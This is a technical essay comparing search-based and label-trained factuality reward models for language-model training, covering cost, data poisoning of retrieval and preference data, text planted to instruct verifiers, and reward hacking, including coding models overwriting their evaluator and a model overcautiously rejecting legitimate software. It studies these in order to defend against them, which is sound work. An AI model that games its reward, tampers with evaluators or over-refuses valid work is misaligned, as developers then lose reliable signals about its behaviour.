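| What to save | Preparation | Per answer with search | Per answer without | Break-even |
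|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 hours | 2.06 s | 0.25 s | about 40,000 answers |
| GPU time | 80 GPU-hours | 33 GPU-seconds | 4 GPU-seconds | about 10,000 answers |
| Searches | 693,000 | 52 | 0 | about 13,000 answers |

The GPU-time figures assume that all 16 GPUs are unavailable for other work during scoring. The search figures count look-ups of any kind. Li and colleagues paid no search fees for the labels because they used a local copy of Wikipedia.

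Their own run made two passes through 13,230 prompts with eight answers each, so it scored about 212,000 answers, far more than any of these break-even points. A run of Meta's size, with 16,000 answers, would save GPU time and searches but finish later, because the preparation would take 20 hours, more than the faster scoring would save.

The break-even point for time depends heavily on how fast the search-based reward is. If giving a single verdict per answer made it four times as fast, scoring would take 0.52 seconds instead of 2.06, and the break-even point would rise from 40,000 to about 270,000 answers, slightly more than in the whole binary-reward run on Qwen3-8B. Making the label-trained model faster has much less effect, since even instant scoring would lower the break-even point only to about 35,000.

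Changing facts add to preparation time. If developers repeat all the preparation $k$ times to keep the labels current, the total becomes $(k+1)P$ and the break-even point rises in proportion. With new labels every three months, preparation would take 80 hours a year, and the label-trained model would save time only if the developers scored more than about 160,000 answers a year. A new base model can require new labels even if no facts have changed.

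Developers could recheck only the claims likely to change. If these made up a tenth of the 693,000, the searches would cost about $69 at Serper's highest price. Developers would still have to retrain the reward model and update the checklists, and Li and colleagues don't say how much of the 20 hours those steps took. Refreshing saved pages is cheaper because it takes one search per prompt and no retraining. For KLCF's prompts, that would be about 13,000 searches, or $13.

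## What do misleading sources do to each design?

Searching is only worthwhile if the reward depends on what the searches find. Li and colleagues tested whether it did for Themis, the early tool-using reward model. They took questions on which Themis had ranked the two answers correctly, then altered the results its tools had returned. For a question about the weather in New York on 24 June 2023, both the good answer and the weather tool gave "Sunny". The researchers changed the tool's result to "Raining", which made the good answer wrong according to the evidence. Themis followed the altered result. Its accuracy, apparently measured against the new evidence, fell only marginally, though the paper gives no exact figure.

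The test shows that Themis's reward depends on the retrieved evidence, and not just on an answer's style or on facts in its weights. It also shows that false evidence can change the reward about as easily as true evidence. If it really was sunny that day, training on the altered reward would make a false answer more likely. The test was simple, because the altered result was the only evidence and it stated the weather outright. A web search usually returns several pages, which may contradict each other.

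The altered result wouldn't affect a label-trained reward model, but false evidence could have similarly misled whoever made its labels.

Sources can be wrong by accident or conflict with each other. Someone can also plant pages to mislead the verifier, or put text on a page that addresses the verifier directly.

### Accidental errors and conflicts

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it, whereas the FActScore team assumed a source that doesn't contradict itself. If a biography's ten claims each depended on a randomly chosen Wikipedia fact, at least one of those facts would be contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia about 28% of the time. The estimate leaves out errors that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts, such as a wrong birth year on the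 only page about an obscure botanist.

The open web also contains many weak sites. *SafeSearch* (2025) collected the top ten Google results for a set of queries and flagged 380 of the 8,933 websites (4.3%) as probable content farms, which publish shallow articles to attract search traffic. In a separate test, access to search made a model more likely to acknowledge risky medical treatments, often because of sources such as anecdotal blogs.

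*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of questions paired with conflicting information from different sources. Fact-checking systems that retrieve evidence became less reliable when the sources disagreed and differed in credibility.

How conflicting sources affect training depends on the reward formula. Suppose the page based on the parish register gives the botanist's birth year as 1841 and an amateur family tree gives 1847. Under VeriScore's definitions, both years are inconclusive, so precision gives no credit for either and the contradiction-only score penalizes neither. The binary reward could give 0 to a biography with either year, because each year contradicts one of the pages. None of the three rewards gives the policy a signal about which year is right. With the binary reward, the policy can also raise its score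 by leaving the birth year out.

If the search finds only the family tree, an answer of 1847 gets a higher reward. A wrong page can therefore do more harm when no other page contradicts it.

### Pages planted to mislead

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, tested question-answering systems that retrieve passages before they answer. For each target question, they added five misleading texts to a collection of 2,681,468. On one set of questions, the system then gave the wrong answer they had chosen 97% of the time. Five texts can be enough because the model reads only the few passages that the search returns. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the method works only when those passages include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. Obscure subjects are probably easier targets, because fewer pages give the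 correct answer.

*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested automated fact-checkers, which are closer to a factuality reward. Two, DEFAME and InFact, check a claim in smaller steps and search for evidence on each. A third, simpler system searches only for the whole claim. Each claim had its own collection of evidence, averaging 823 texts, so adding 1% meant about eight planted texts and adding 8% meant about 66.

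The table shows how many verdicts changed from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse. It includes only claims that the system had judged correctly before the researchers planted anything.

| System | Plain false statements, 1% | Instructions to the verifier, 1% | Tailored false evidence, 1% | Tailored false evidence, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 17.8% | 19.3% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 14.6% | 16.1% | 46.0% | 59.9% |
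| Simple system | 24.2% | 34.7% | 43.4% | 65.7% |

About eight tailored texts reversed more than 40% of the verdicts in every system. If changes to "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" are also counted, 56% to 68% of the verdicts became wrong. Eight times as many texts reversed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as many verdicts. Some reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, since the researchers selected claims that each system had judged correctly once and the language model's outputs were partly random.

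The attack also used the fact-checkers' written explanations to identify the evidence that had mattered most to the verdict. This raised the share of reversed verdicts by up to 12.4 percentage points. A tool-using reward model can produce similar records, but its developers can keep them private during training.

The main *Fact2Fiction* results used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Yimeng Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models that search the web. The models answered requests for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology, while the researchers replaced up to three of the ten search results to plant a recommendation. On average, the models endorsed the planted recommendation 13.4% of the time. The rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

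| Planted material | Average across models | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Search snippet that doesn't match its page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page that looks authoritative | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Several pages that appear to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An authoritative-looking page and others that cite it | 37.2% | 75.0% |

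These percentages may not carry over to factual verdicts, because recommending a product is a different task from checking a birth year. The study also didn't include Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.3-70B, the verifiers in the two main studies of search-based rewards. But the models differed so much that developers should test a verifier against planted pages before using it as a reward.

### Text addressed to the verifier

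A web page can contain an instruction to any language model that reads it, such as an order to accept a certain claim. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) explains that such an instruction can work because the model receives its task and the untrusted text together, both in ordinary language, so it may treat part of the page as part of its task.

In these tests, instructions did much less damage than false evidence. In DEFAME and InFact, they reversed only 1.5 percentage points more verdicts than plain false statements did, compared with 10.5 points more in the simple system. He and colleagues suggest that searches rarely return such instructions because they don't resemble relevant evidence. That may explain the result for InFact, where planted instructions made up 16% of the retrieved texts. But they made up 43% in DEFAME, so the model must have read many of them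 without following them.

The answer itself is also untrusted text, and both designs read it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards, mostly for mathematics and code. In one study, language models acting as judges accepted wrong answers that consisted of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. In another, simple patterns often misled verifiers that write out their verdicts, while discriminative verifiers resisted them. A label-trained reward model that only outputs a number may therefore be harder to mislead with such answers, though this depends on its architecture, not on how its labels were made.

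### Damage that stays in the weights

Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, come closest to measuring how long the damage lasts. They added five misleading sentences per claim to the training evidence, then trained a classifier to judge claims from retrieved evidence. The misleading sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence in one dataset and 7.4% in the other. The labels and the test evidence stayed correct.

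The F1 score fell from about 0.27 to 0.14, roughly the level of random guessing, on the dataset with six possible labels, and from about 0.57 to 0.53 on the dataset with three. The test evidence was clean, so the damage must have been in the classifier's weights. The classifier had probably learned to ignore or misread evidence because the misleading sentences in its training data pointed away from the correct labels. FENCE, the verifier that Xie and colleagues trained on claims and documents, could be vulnerable to the same problem.

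If a reward model never reads evidence, a false page would instead affect it by changing its training labels. OpenReward's pairs are especially vulnerable because their labels favour the answer written with the document, even if the document is wrong.

A small number of bad labels can do a lot of damage. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study in which altering as little as 0.5% of the preference data for DPO planted a hidden harmful behaviour in a language model. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), altered preference data made reward models favour answers that mentioned chosen names positively or negatively. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary preference data stayed about the same, so a standard accuracy test would not reveal the problem. In both cases, the attackers controlled the preference data directly. Someone who can only plant web pages has less control, because the search must return each page and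 the verifier must accept it.

The two designs compare as follows:

| | Tool-using reward model | Label-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| When false pages can affect it | At every search | Only during labelling |
| How long its scores stay wrong | Until someone corrects or removes the page | Until developers retrain it |
| How to trace an error | Check the record of searches | Check the evidence saved with each label, if anyone saved it |
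| How to repair it | Remove or replace the page | Correct the labels and retrain |

KLCF's developers finished their retrieval in a preparation stage of about 20 hours, so a page planted afterward could not affect their reward. Running FActScore on every answer in the same training run would have taken about 11 million searches, and a false page that appeared at any point during the run could have affected the reward. But a false page that was online only during those 20 hours could affect KLCF's scores for as long as anyone used its labels.

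Saved pages have some of the advantages of both designs. Once developers have fetched the pages, new pages on the web can't affect the reward. If a saved page turns out to be false, developers can delete it without retraining the reward model.

Either way, developers may also have to repair the policy. Suppose rewards based on a false page have trained it to say that the botanist was born in 1847. Deleting the page corrects future rewards but doesn't change the policy's weights. If training uses each prompt only once, as Meta's run did, the policy may never get a correct reward for that birth year. With a tool-using reward model, developers could find the affected answers in the search records and train on those prompts again. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats tracing errors to their source as a separate stage of defence.

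Bad labels can be harder to find. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) looked for them by measuring preference strength in each pair. The weakest 20% of pairs significantly lowered the reward model's performance, and flipping their labels before retraining improved it. This method can catch labels that conflict with the rest of the data, but it probably wouldn't catch a false birth year, because no other pair would concern that botanist. If the developers had saved the evidence for each label, they could find every label that relied on the false page and recheck only those.

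### Training towards a wrong page

False pages can mislead a policy even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Suppose the search returns only the amateur family tree. The policy writes eight biographies that differ only in the birth year: six give the correct year, 1841, and two give the family tree's false year, 1847. The binary reward gives 0 to the correct biographies and 1 to the false ones. In GRPO, the false biographies then get an advantage of about +1.7 and the correct ones about −0.6, so training pushes the policy towards the wrong year.

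Gupta and Joshi describe how verifier errors affect learning with a number $J$:

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

$\rho^+$ is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and $\rho^-$ is the chance that it rejects a correct one. If these are 20% and 10%, correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones earn 0.2, and the difference, $J$, is 0.7. Random errors mostly slow learning down as long as $J$ is above zero. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions used to train Qwen2.5-7B. The model's score on a maths test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without the reversals.

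The family tree causes systematic errors. The verifier accepts every biography with 1847 and rejects every one with 1841, so for this fact both error rates are 100% and $J$ is −1. Training pushes the model toward the wrong date even if $J$ averages 0.7 over all topics.

The result from mathematics is also less reassuring for facts. A policy can use the same mathematical skill on many questions, so correct rewards on some can make up for wrong rewards on others. But correct rewards about other people will not teach it this botanist's birth year. A few wrong pages on unrelated topics would probably give the policy a few false beliefs and do little wider damage.

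A pattern shared by many wrong pages is more dangerous. If many health sites recommend the same kind of useless remedy, the policy can learn that recommending such remedies tends to earn a reward, and then recommend them for other illnesses. In a controlled arithmetic test covered by Gupta and Joshi, the reward wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained with a correct reward.

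When misleading sources produce wrong labels, a reward model trained on those labels can learn the pattern of errors and apply it to claims that nobody checked. A tool-using reward model searches for evidence on each new claim, so it may still find reliable pages that correct the score.

### When the policy influences what its scorer reads

A policy can affect the evidence through the wording of its answers. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered no web pages but reworded 1,642 claims to mislead fact-checkers that search the web, while trying to keep the meaning the same. The accuracy of one fact-checker, DEFAME, fell from 78.7% to 53.7%, and that of two others fell by 15 to 16 percentage points. The new wordings interfered with both the searches and the reasoning about the results. Some of the drop may reflect changes in meaning, because the final check allowed small shifts.

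The researchers used a program that looked for misleading wordings. Reinforcement learning could find similar wordings by trial and error, although the studies of factuality rewards discussed earlier don't report this. The binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues could make this possible, because it selects passages by the words they share with the policy's answer. VeriScore extracts claims and rewrites them in plain language before searching, which should reduce the effect of the answer's wording on which passages are retrieved.

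A policy that can use tools might also be able to change the sources. Gupta and Joshi include a study of coding models that could overwrite the program evaluating them. One model ended up exploiting this access in 99.9% of its attempts, and only 1.2% of its solutions were correct. In a similar study, the behaviour appeared in two of eight training runs when the models had seen no earlier examples of it. For a factuality reward, the equivalent would be a policy that could edit the pages its reward model searches.

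Developers should not let a policy edit any source its scorer reads. This is easier to guarantee with a private collection of saved pages than with the live web. A label-trained reward model has an advantage here because it reads no sources during training, although the policy still controls the answer it reads.

### Defences and their costs

**Curated sources** exclude many unreliable pages. Qazi and colleagues note that encyclopedias have editorial controls that the open web lacks, although Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The main drawback of curated sources is that they cover fewer claims. Suppose that the open web has evidence for 80% of claims and the verifier is right on 85% of those, while a curated collection has evidence for 60% and the verifier is right on 92%. If the judge is right on 70% of the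 claims without evidence, overall accuracy is 82% with the open web and 83% with the curated collection. If the curated collection covered only half the claims, its overall accuracy would be 81%.

**Frozen copies** protect the reward from pages planted after the copy was made, and let developers inspect the evidence before training. But they go out of date and preserve any errors already present. If someone vandalizes a Wikipedia page, an editor may correct it within minutes, but a copy made in between keeps the false version. Qazi and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could insert material into widely used datasets for under $60 by exploiting the timing of such copies or buying expired web domains.

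**Agreement between sources** limits the influence of any one page. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the retrieved passages into separate groups, had a language model answer from each group, and combined the answers. For some questions, this guaranteed a minimum answer quality as long as the number of planted passages stayed below a limit.

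The guarantee can't cover every question because planted passages can outnumber the ones that give the correct answer. Suppose a verifier reads ten passages separately and takes a simple vote, and three of the passages are planted with the same false birth year. If the other seven all give the correct year, it wins seven to three, but if only two of them mention the birth year, the false year wins three to two. Facts about obscure people are therefore the hardest to protect this way, since fewer passages mention them.

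Pages that agree may also not be independent. Chen, Ren and colleagues found that models endorsed planted recommendations more often when more distinct sources supported them, while repeating the same source had no such effect. A verifier that only counted websites would therefore be vulnerable to this kind of false agreement. Several family-tree sites might also have copied 1847 from one another without intending to deceive.

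Reading passages separately also takes more computing. The binary reward's verifier reads eight passages in one call and would need eight calls to do this. A rule that required two independent sources would reject the botanist's true birth year if only one page gave it. *PRA-RAG* (2026) treats this as a trade-off, where a defence should minimize successful attacks while keeping accuracy above a chosen level. Without the accuracy requirement, a system could resist every attack by refusing to answer.

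**Ratings of source quality** give reliable sites more weight. Ge and colleagues found that adding background information about media sources, both when retrieving evidence and when judging it, helped systems resolve conflicts. The ratings should depend on a site's identity and record, because in the test by Chen, Ren and colleagues, pages that merely looked authoritative misled the models 14.2% of the time. Ratings can also hide good evidence. A local historian's page might have the only accurate transcription of the parish register but be rated low because few people know the site.

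Telling a model to be suspicious of its sources takes fewer resources. Chen, Ren and colleagues tried a prompt about scrutinizing and cross-checking sources, which reduced the number of successful attacks but did not eliminate them. A model can also be too suspicious. In a side test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted every planted recommendation, rejected a legitimate software project in 8 of 10 cases with no planted material. A reward model that behaved like this would give true claims lower scores.

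**Filters** are meant to remove planted passages before the verifier reads them. In *Fact2Fiction*, with 1% planted evidence, a filter that looked for unusually similar passages reduced the share of reversed verdicts from 42.4% to 26.0% for DEFAME and from 46.0% to 26.6% for InFact.

Qazi and colleagues built a filter called GLAD, which compares the meaning and vocabulary of the retrieved passages. It detected 70% to 86% of the misleading sentences and recovered 73% to 80% of the lost performance on the dataset with six labels. On clean evidence, it changed the F1 score by at most 0.012. An older filter, RAGDefender, had a reported detection rate of 94% on other attacks but caught only 27% to 38% of these sentences. GLAD's detection rate could also drop on other attacks, because a single language model wrote all the misleading sentences in the test, without any attempt to evade the filter.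 Qazi and colleagues say the most pressing next step is to test GLAD against an attacker who knows how it works.

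## Can one system use both designs?

Developers can use at least four ways to combine a tool-using reward model with one trained on retrieval-based labels. These differ in what the system searches for and when.

| Combination | What the search does | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Search makes the labels | A tool-using reward model judges answers once, and a cheaper model learns from its verdicts | In training |
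| Search writes a checklist | A program finds out in advance what a good answer to each question should contain | In training, including two systems from 2026 |
| Search settles doubtful cases | A cheap model scores every answer, and search rescores those it is unsure about | In training, but only with a judge that doesn't search |
| Search checks a random sample | Search rescores a few answers to test whether the cheap model still works | Only in parts |

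### A searching model makes the labels

A tool-using reward model can run the searches behind another model's training labels.

*OpenReward* tried this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several candidate answers to each prompt. OpenReward picked the preferred answer 75.18% of the time, compared with 68.87% for RM-R1, which doesn't search. The researchers then trained language models by DPO on the pairs each reward model selected. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on a test of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), an exam in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and a trivia quiz (TriviaQA).

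| Source of the DPO pairs | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.04% | 48.55% | 50.19% | 45.93% |
| RM-R1 | 41.00% | 48.81% | 51.53% | 47.11% |
| OpenReward | 43.33% | 50.63% | 50.12% | 48.03% |

The paper reports gains of 4.57% for OpenReward and 2.57% for RM-R1 relative to the starting average, or 2.1 and 1.2 percentage points. OpenReward's labels didn't help on TriviaQA, which depends most directly on recalling facts, though they did help a smaller 3-billion-parameter model there. These results are modest evidence that better labels make a better policy, but they don't show that search made the labels better, because OpenReward and RM-R1 also differ in their training.

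DPO trains the policy directly, so these experiments did not produce a reusable reward model that takes little compute to run. *Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, did produce one. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the checkable claims in a set of long answers and used web search to label each as supported or hallucinated. Small classifiers called probes learned to predict those labels from the internal activations of Gemma-3-12B-IT, the model Goodfire wanted to improve. When a probe flags a claim during training, the policy receives a separate prompt and must keep, retract or correct the claim. Other probes, trained on Gemini's grades for such repairs, supply the main part of the reward.

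Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. The researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. The $3,818 seems to exclude the cost of the searches that produced the probes' training labels.

Hallucinations fell by 58%, but most of that reduction requires the probes to keep running after training. Of the 58 points, 35 came from inserting repairs into each answer while the model was still writing it, 13 came from the repairs themselves, and only 10 came from the policy hallucinating less on its own. Attaching the probes to the untrained model already reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. The 10-point gain seems real, because the trained policy made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6).

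The model that needs less compute doesn't consult evidence at evaluation time. With repairs inserted, the probes caught 56% of hallucinations, and 15% of the claims they flagged were not hallucinations. A policy might also learn to produce activations that score well on a probe without becoming more accurate. To prevent this, the researchers computed the training reward from a frozen copy of the original model. They think this worked, but say longer training could change the result.

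### Search writes a checklist for each question

KLCF draws its checklists from the base model's own answers, while other systems search for the question itself. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, describe one for models that search before they answer. They call the checklist a rubric and build it in four steps:

1. A program searches a large collection of web pages for the question, and a language model discards passages from the wrong period.
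2. The language model uses each remaining passage to write new queries, for example by replacing a name with a related one or changing a date or place. The program keeps searching until it finds no new passages or the new queries repeat old ones.
3. The language model extracts facts of about 10 to 20 words each, removes those that don't help to answer the question, and merges duplicates.
4. It marks each fact as "vital", with a weight of 1, or "okay", with a weight of 0.5.

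During scoring, a verifier compares every paragraph of an answer with the checklist. An item earns 1 if a paragraph fully supports it, 0.5 if a paragraph partly supports it, and 0 otherwise. The best paragraph counts. With $w_i$ for the weight of an item and $v_i$ for what it earned, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the botanist's checklist has two vital items, his birth in 1841 and the expedition that made him known, and one "okay" item, his birthplace. A biography gives his birth year as 1847, describes the expedition and names only the county where he was born. It scores (0 + 1 + 0.25)/2.5, or 0.5. Leaving out the birth year would produce the same score, because this formula gives no credit for either a wrong fact or a missing one. An invented anecdote would not lower the score, since no item covers it. The checklist measures coverage, so a developer who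 also wants precision has to add another reward.

The verifier, Search-Gen-V, has 4 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues trained it to reproduce verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash, then measured how well several verifiers matched Gemini on new answers. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Verifier | Parameters | 84 web-search questions | DeepResearch Bench (long reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
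| Qwen3-4B, before this training | 4 billion | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Search-Gen-V | 4 billion | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Search-Gen-V nearly matches a model almost 60 times its size. But the comparison favours Search-Gen-V, because Gemini supplied both its training labels and the correct answers for the test. Its agreement with people could be lower.

The main drawback is preparation time. Building a checklist took one to two hours per question, so building checklists for 3,000 questions one after another would take 3,000 to 6,000 hours. Ma and colleagues had not yet used the verifier in reinforcement learning.

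Two systems from 2026 used search-built checklists in training. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence before writing the question, reversing the usual order. Its program picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, retrieves documents, and splits the topic into progressively narrower sub-questions that the documents can answer. A language model then writes one research question that covers the chosen sub-questions, along with an average of seven checklist items. About 9,000 question–checklist pairs cost $180 in language model fees, or two cents each.

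Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on these pairs with GRPO. The checklist supplied half the reward, and the rest came from format, citations and the use of search. After 750 GPU-hours, the model averaged 68.3 on three tests of research reports, while a model of the same size from *DR Tulu* (2025) averaged 68.2 after about 9,700. DR Tulu's checklists change during training in response to what the policy writes, which should make them harder to exploit than a fixed list. The comparison may not hold in other conditions, though. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated search tool and scored a DR Tulu model at 67.1 on ResearchQA, one of the three tests. Zhu and colleagues had measured 74.3 for DR Tulu on the same test.

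Zhu and colleagues tested the checklists more directly by replacing three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. Their checklists failed to rank the original above the altered copy in 46 cases, compared with 99 for checklists that a model wrote after searching on the finished question.

Searching alone didn't make the checklists better for training. In shorter runs, policies averaged 67.1 with the evidence-first checklists, 64.8 with checklists written from the question alone, and 63.3 with checklists written after a search for the question. The passages from a single search may add side issues to a checklist. However, all three runs used questions that Zhu and colleagues had written from their own evidence, which gives the evidence-first checklists an advantage. The evidence-first method also can't make a checklist for a question a user has already asked.

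The system from Mei and colleagues uses both designs. A search agent investigates each question over several rounds, and a language model turns its findings into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. Some requirements forbid a likely mistake, so the checklist for the botanist question could include the requirement that the answer not give 1847. These requirements catch only errors that the agent anticipated. Trained on 1,000 questions with checklists from GPT-5, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 69.9 to 73.7 on ResearchQA. It reached 73.2 with the checklists that came with the training datasets. The main experiments vary who writes the checklist but not whether the writer searches, so they don't show how much the search contributed.

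### Search only where the cheap model is unsure

A label-trained reward model could score every answer and pass only the doubtful ones to a search. Suppose the cheap score costs 1 unit, a search costs 50, and 20% of answers are doubtful. The average cost is

$$1 + 0.2 \times 50 = 11$$

which is 78% less than searching for every answer. The saving disappears only when the share of doubtful answers reaches 98%.

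The combined system's accuracy depends on where the cheap model makes its mistakes. In every row of the next table, the cheap model is right about 86% of all answers, search is right about 90%, and the average cost is 11.

| Where the cheap model's errors fall | Accuracy when sure | Accuracy when unsure | Accuracy after searching the unsure 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among unsure scores | 95% | 50% | 94% |
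| Evenly | 86% | 86% | 87% |
| Only among sure scores | 82.5% | 100% | 84% |

In the first row, the combination does better than searching on every answer, because the model that doesn't search is more accurate than search on the answers it is sure about. In the last row, search makes the results worse because it replaces good scores with slightly less reliable ones. It also can't correct the model's confident mistakes, since it is never used on those answers.

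Training a policy probably moves a system down this table, because false claims that look doubtful tend to lose their reward, while those the system confidently accepts are not searched. The average cost can fall at the same time, which could look like progress. For example, if confident errors replace doubtful ones and the share of searched answers drops from 20% to 10%, the average cost drops from 11 to 6.

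Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested this arrangement with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that does not search, as the stronger judge. (Zhenghao Xu, the first author, is not the Xu who led the work on TIR-Judge.) Their reward model compares two answers and estimates how much the pair differs from its training data. They chose this measure over the gap between the two scores because close scores may only mean that people would disagree about which answer is better, and a stronger judge can't fix that.

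The table shows accuracy on two sets of answer pairs. The hard part of RM-Bench contains pairs in which the worse answer has the more appealing style.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 68.0% | 44.9% |
| 42–44%, chosen at random | 89.1% | 77.1% | 59.1% |
| 42–44%, the most uncertain | 91.6% | 81.9% | 65.3% |
| All | 92.3% | 88.1% | 78.9% |

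Choosing pairs by uncertainty clearly beat choosing them at random. On RewardBench, it achieved most of the improvement available from the expensive judge. On the hard pairs, it fell nearly 14 points short of the judge, because the cheap model made mistakes on pairs where its measured uncertainty was low. These pairs are the most like the two biographies of the botanist, where the one with the wrong date is written in a smoother style.

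The time taken also fell by less than the number of calls. Sending 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs took 55% as long as sending all of them, because uncertain pairs needed longer reasoning. Doubtful factual claims may likewise need more searches than ordinary ones, so a flat figure of 50 units is probably too low.

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct online with this reward. On Arena-Hard, a chatbot test, the policy won 29.8% of comparisons when the judge handled the most uncertain 18% of pairs, 28.5% when the judge handled a similar number of random pairs, and 28.1% with no judge. These differences are small, and the test measures general quality rather than factual accuracy.

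Fact-checking systems already decide claim by claim whether to search, as EAVer does. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) measures a model's certainty by how strongly it favours one verdict over the other. To measure consistency, it has the model argue both that the claim is true and that it is false, and a program scores how far the arguments contradict each other. The system skips the search when the model is certain and its reasoning is consistent. If the model is uncertain but consistent, it probably lacks a particular fact, so the system runs a targeted search. If the model is uncertain and inconsistent, the system searches for evidence on the points where the arguments contradict each other most.

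In *FIRE* (2024), the model chooses after each step between giving a verdict and searching again. On one set of claims, the tested models were confident enough to make no searches. Skipping searches saves money if the verdicts are right, but EAVer's high-confidence verdicts were wrong 15% of the time. Searching more doesn't always help, either. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* cites a study in which web search improved verdicts on political claims but not on claims taken from Wikipedia, which language models have probably seen many times in training.

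None of these fact-checkers served as a reward for training another model. *Features as Rewards* suggests sending a claim to a more resource-intensive verifier when a probe has low confidence, but leaves this for future work.

### Search checks a random sample

To find confident mistakes, developers can also have the search-based model check a random sample of the answers that the model without search was sure about, and track how often the two models disagree.

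Suppose the reward model that doesn't search is initially wrong on 10% of its confident verdicts, search is also wrong on 10%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens 18% of the time. If the policy finds a weakness and the first model's error rate doubles to 20%, disagreement rises to 26%. With 100 checked answers, chance alone typically moves the measured disagreement rate by about 4 points, so an 8-point rise could be luck. With 400, chance typically moves it by about 2 points, so the same rise is unlikely to be luck.

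This adds little work. The binary-reward run on Qwen3-8B scored 128 answers per step. If the model that doesn't search were sure about 80% of them and developers searched for evidence on 5% of those, they would check about five extra answers per step and collect 400 in roughly 80 of the run's 2,000 or so steps. Scoring an answer would take 13 units on average, up from 11.

A rare exploit would not show up in the overall disagreement rate. If 0.5% of answers exploited some new weakness, 400 checks would include about two of them, so someone should read the disagreements as well as count them. Developers could also sample the highest-scoring answers more heavily, since answers that exploit the reward model tend to score high.

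The studies covered here use only parts of this method. Xu and colleagues sent random pairs to their judge, but only as a baseline for comparison with choosing pairs by uncertainty, and they used the verdicts as rewards without checking for drift. The Goodfire researchers came closer by having Gemini grade the policy's repairs at several points in training. The share of successful repairs rose as training progressed. If the policy had been fooling the probes, Gemini's grades should have stalled or fallen while the reward kept rising. However, the researchers used these grades to evaluate their method, not to decide when to stop or retrain.

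Mei and colleagues tested a warning sign that needs no search. In one experiment, each newly trained policy wrote the checklists for the next round of training. They tracked the share of rewards that were either 0 or at least 0.99, since rewards tend to pile up at the extremes when they stop measuring quality. For a model with 30 billion parameters, this share was 9.6% in the first round, 5.4% in the second and 19.5% in the third. Their rule is to stop training when the share exceeds both 15% and twice its previous value, which happened in the third round. They deliberately continued, and in the fourth round the model's score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7. The signal also gave one round of warning with a 14-billion-parameter model. But it would miss moderately inflated scores, which a search could still catch.

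When a check finds drift, the answers it labeled using search can become new training data for the reward model that doesn't search. Xu and colleagues propose something similar, training the reward model on the pairs that were sent to the stronger judge, but they haven't tried it. Because the new labels would be for the current policy's answers, they would cover the mistakes that policy makes now.

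A sample check misses any error that the search behind it misses. If the original label came from the family tree that gives 1847, and the later check finds the same page, the two verdicts agree and the error goes unnoticed. Checking part of the sample by hand or with a different collection of sources would make this less likely.
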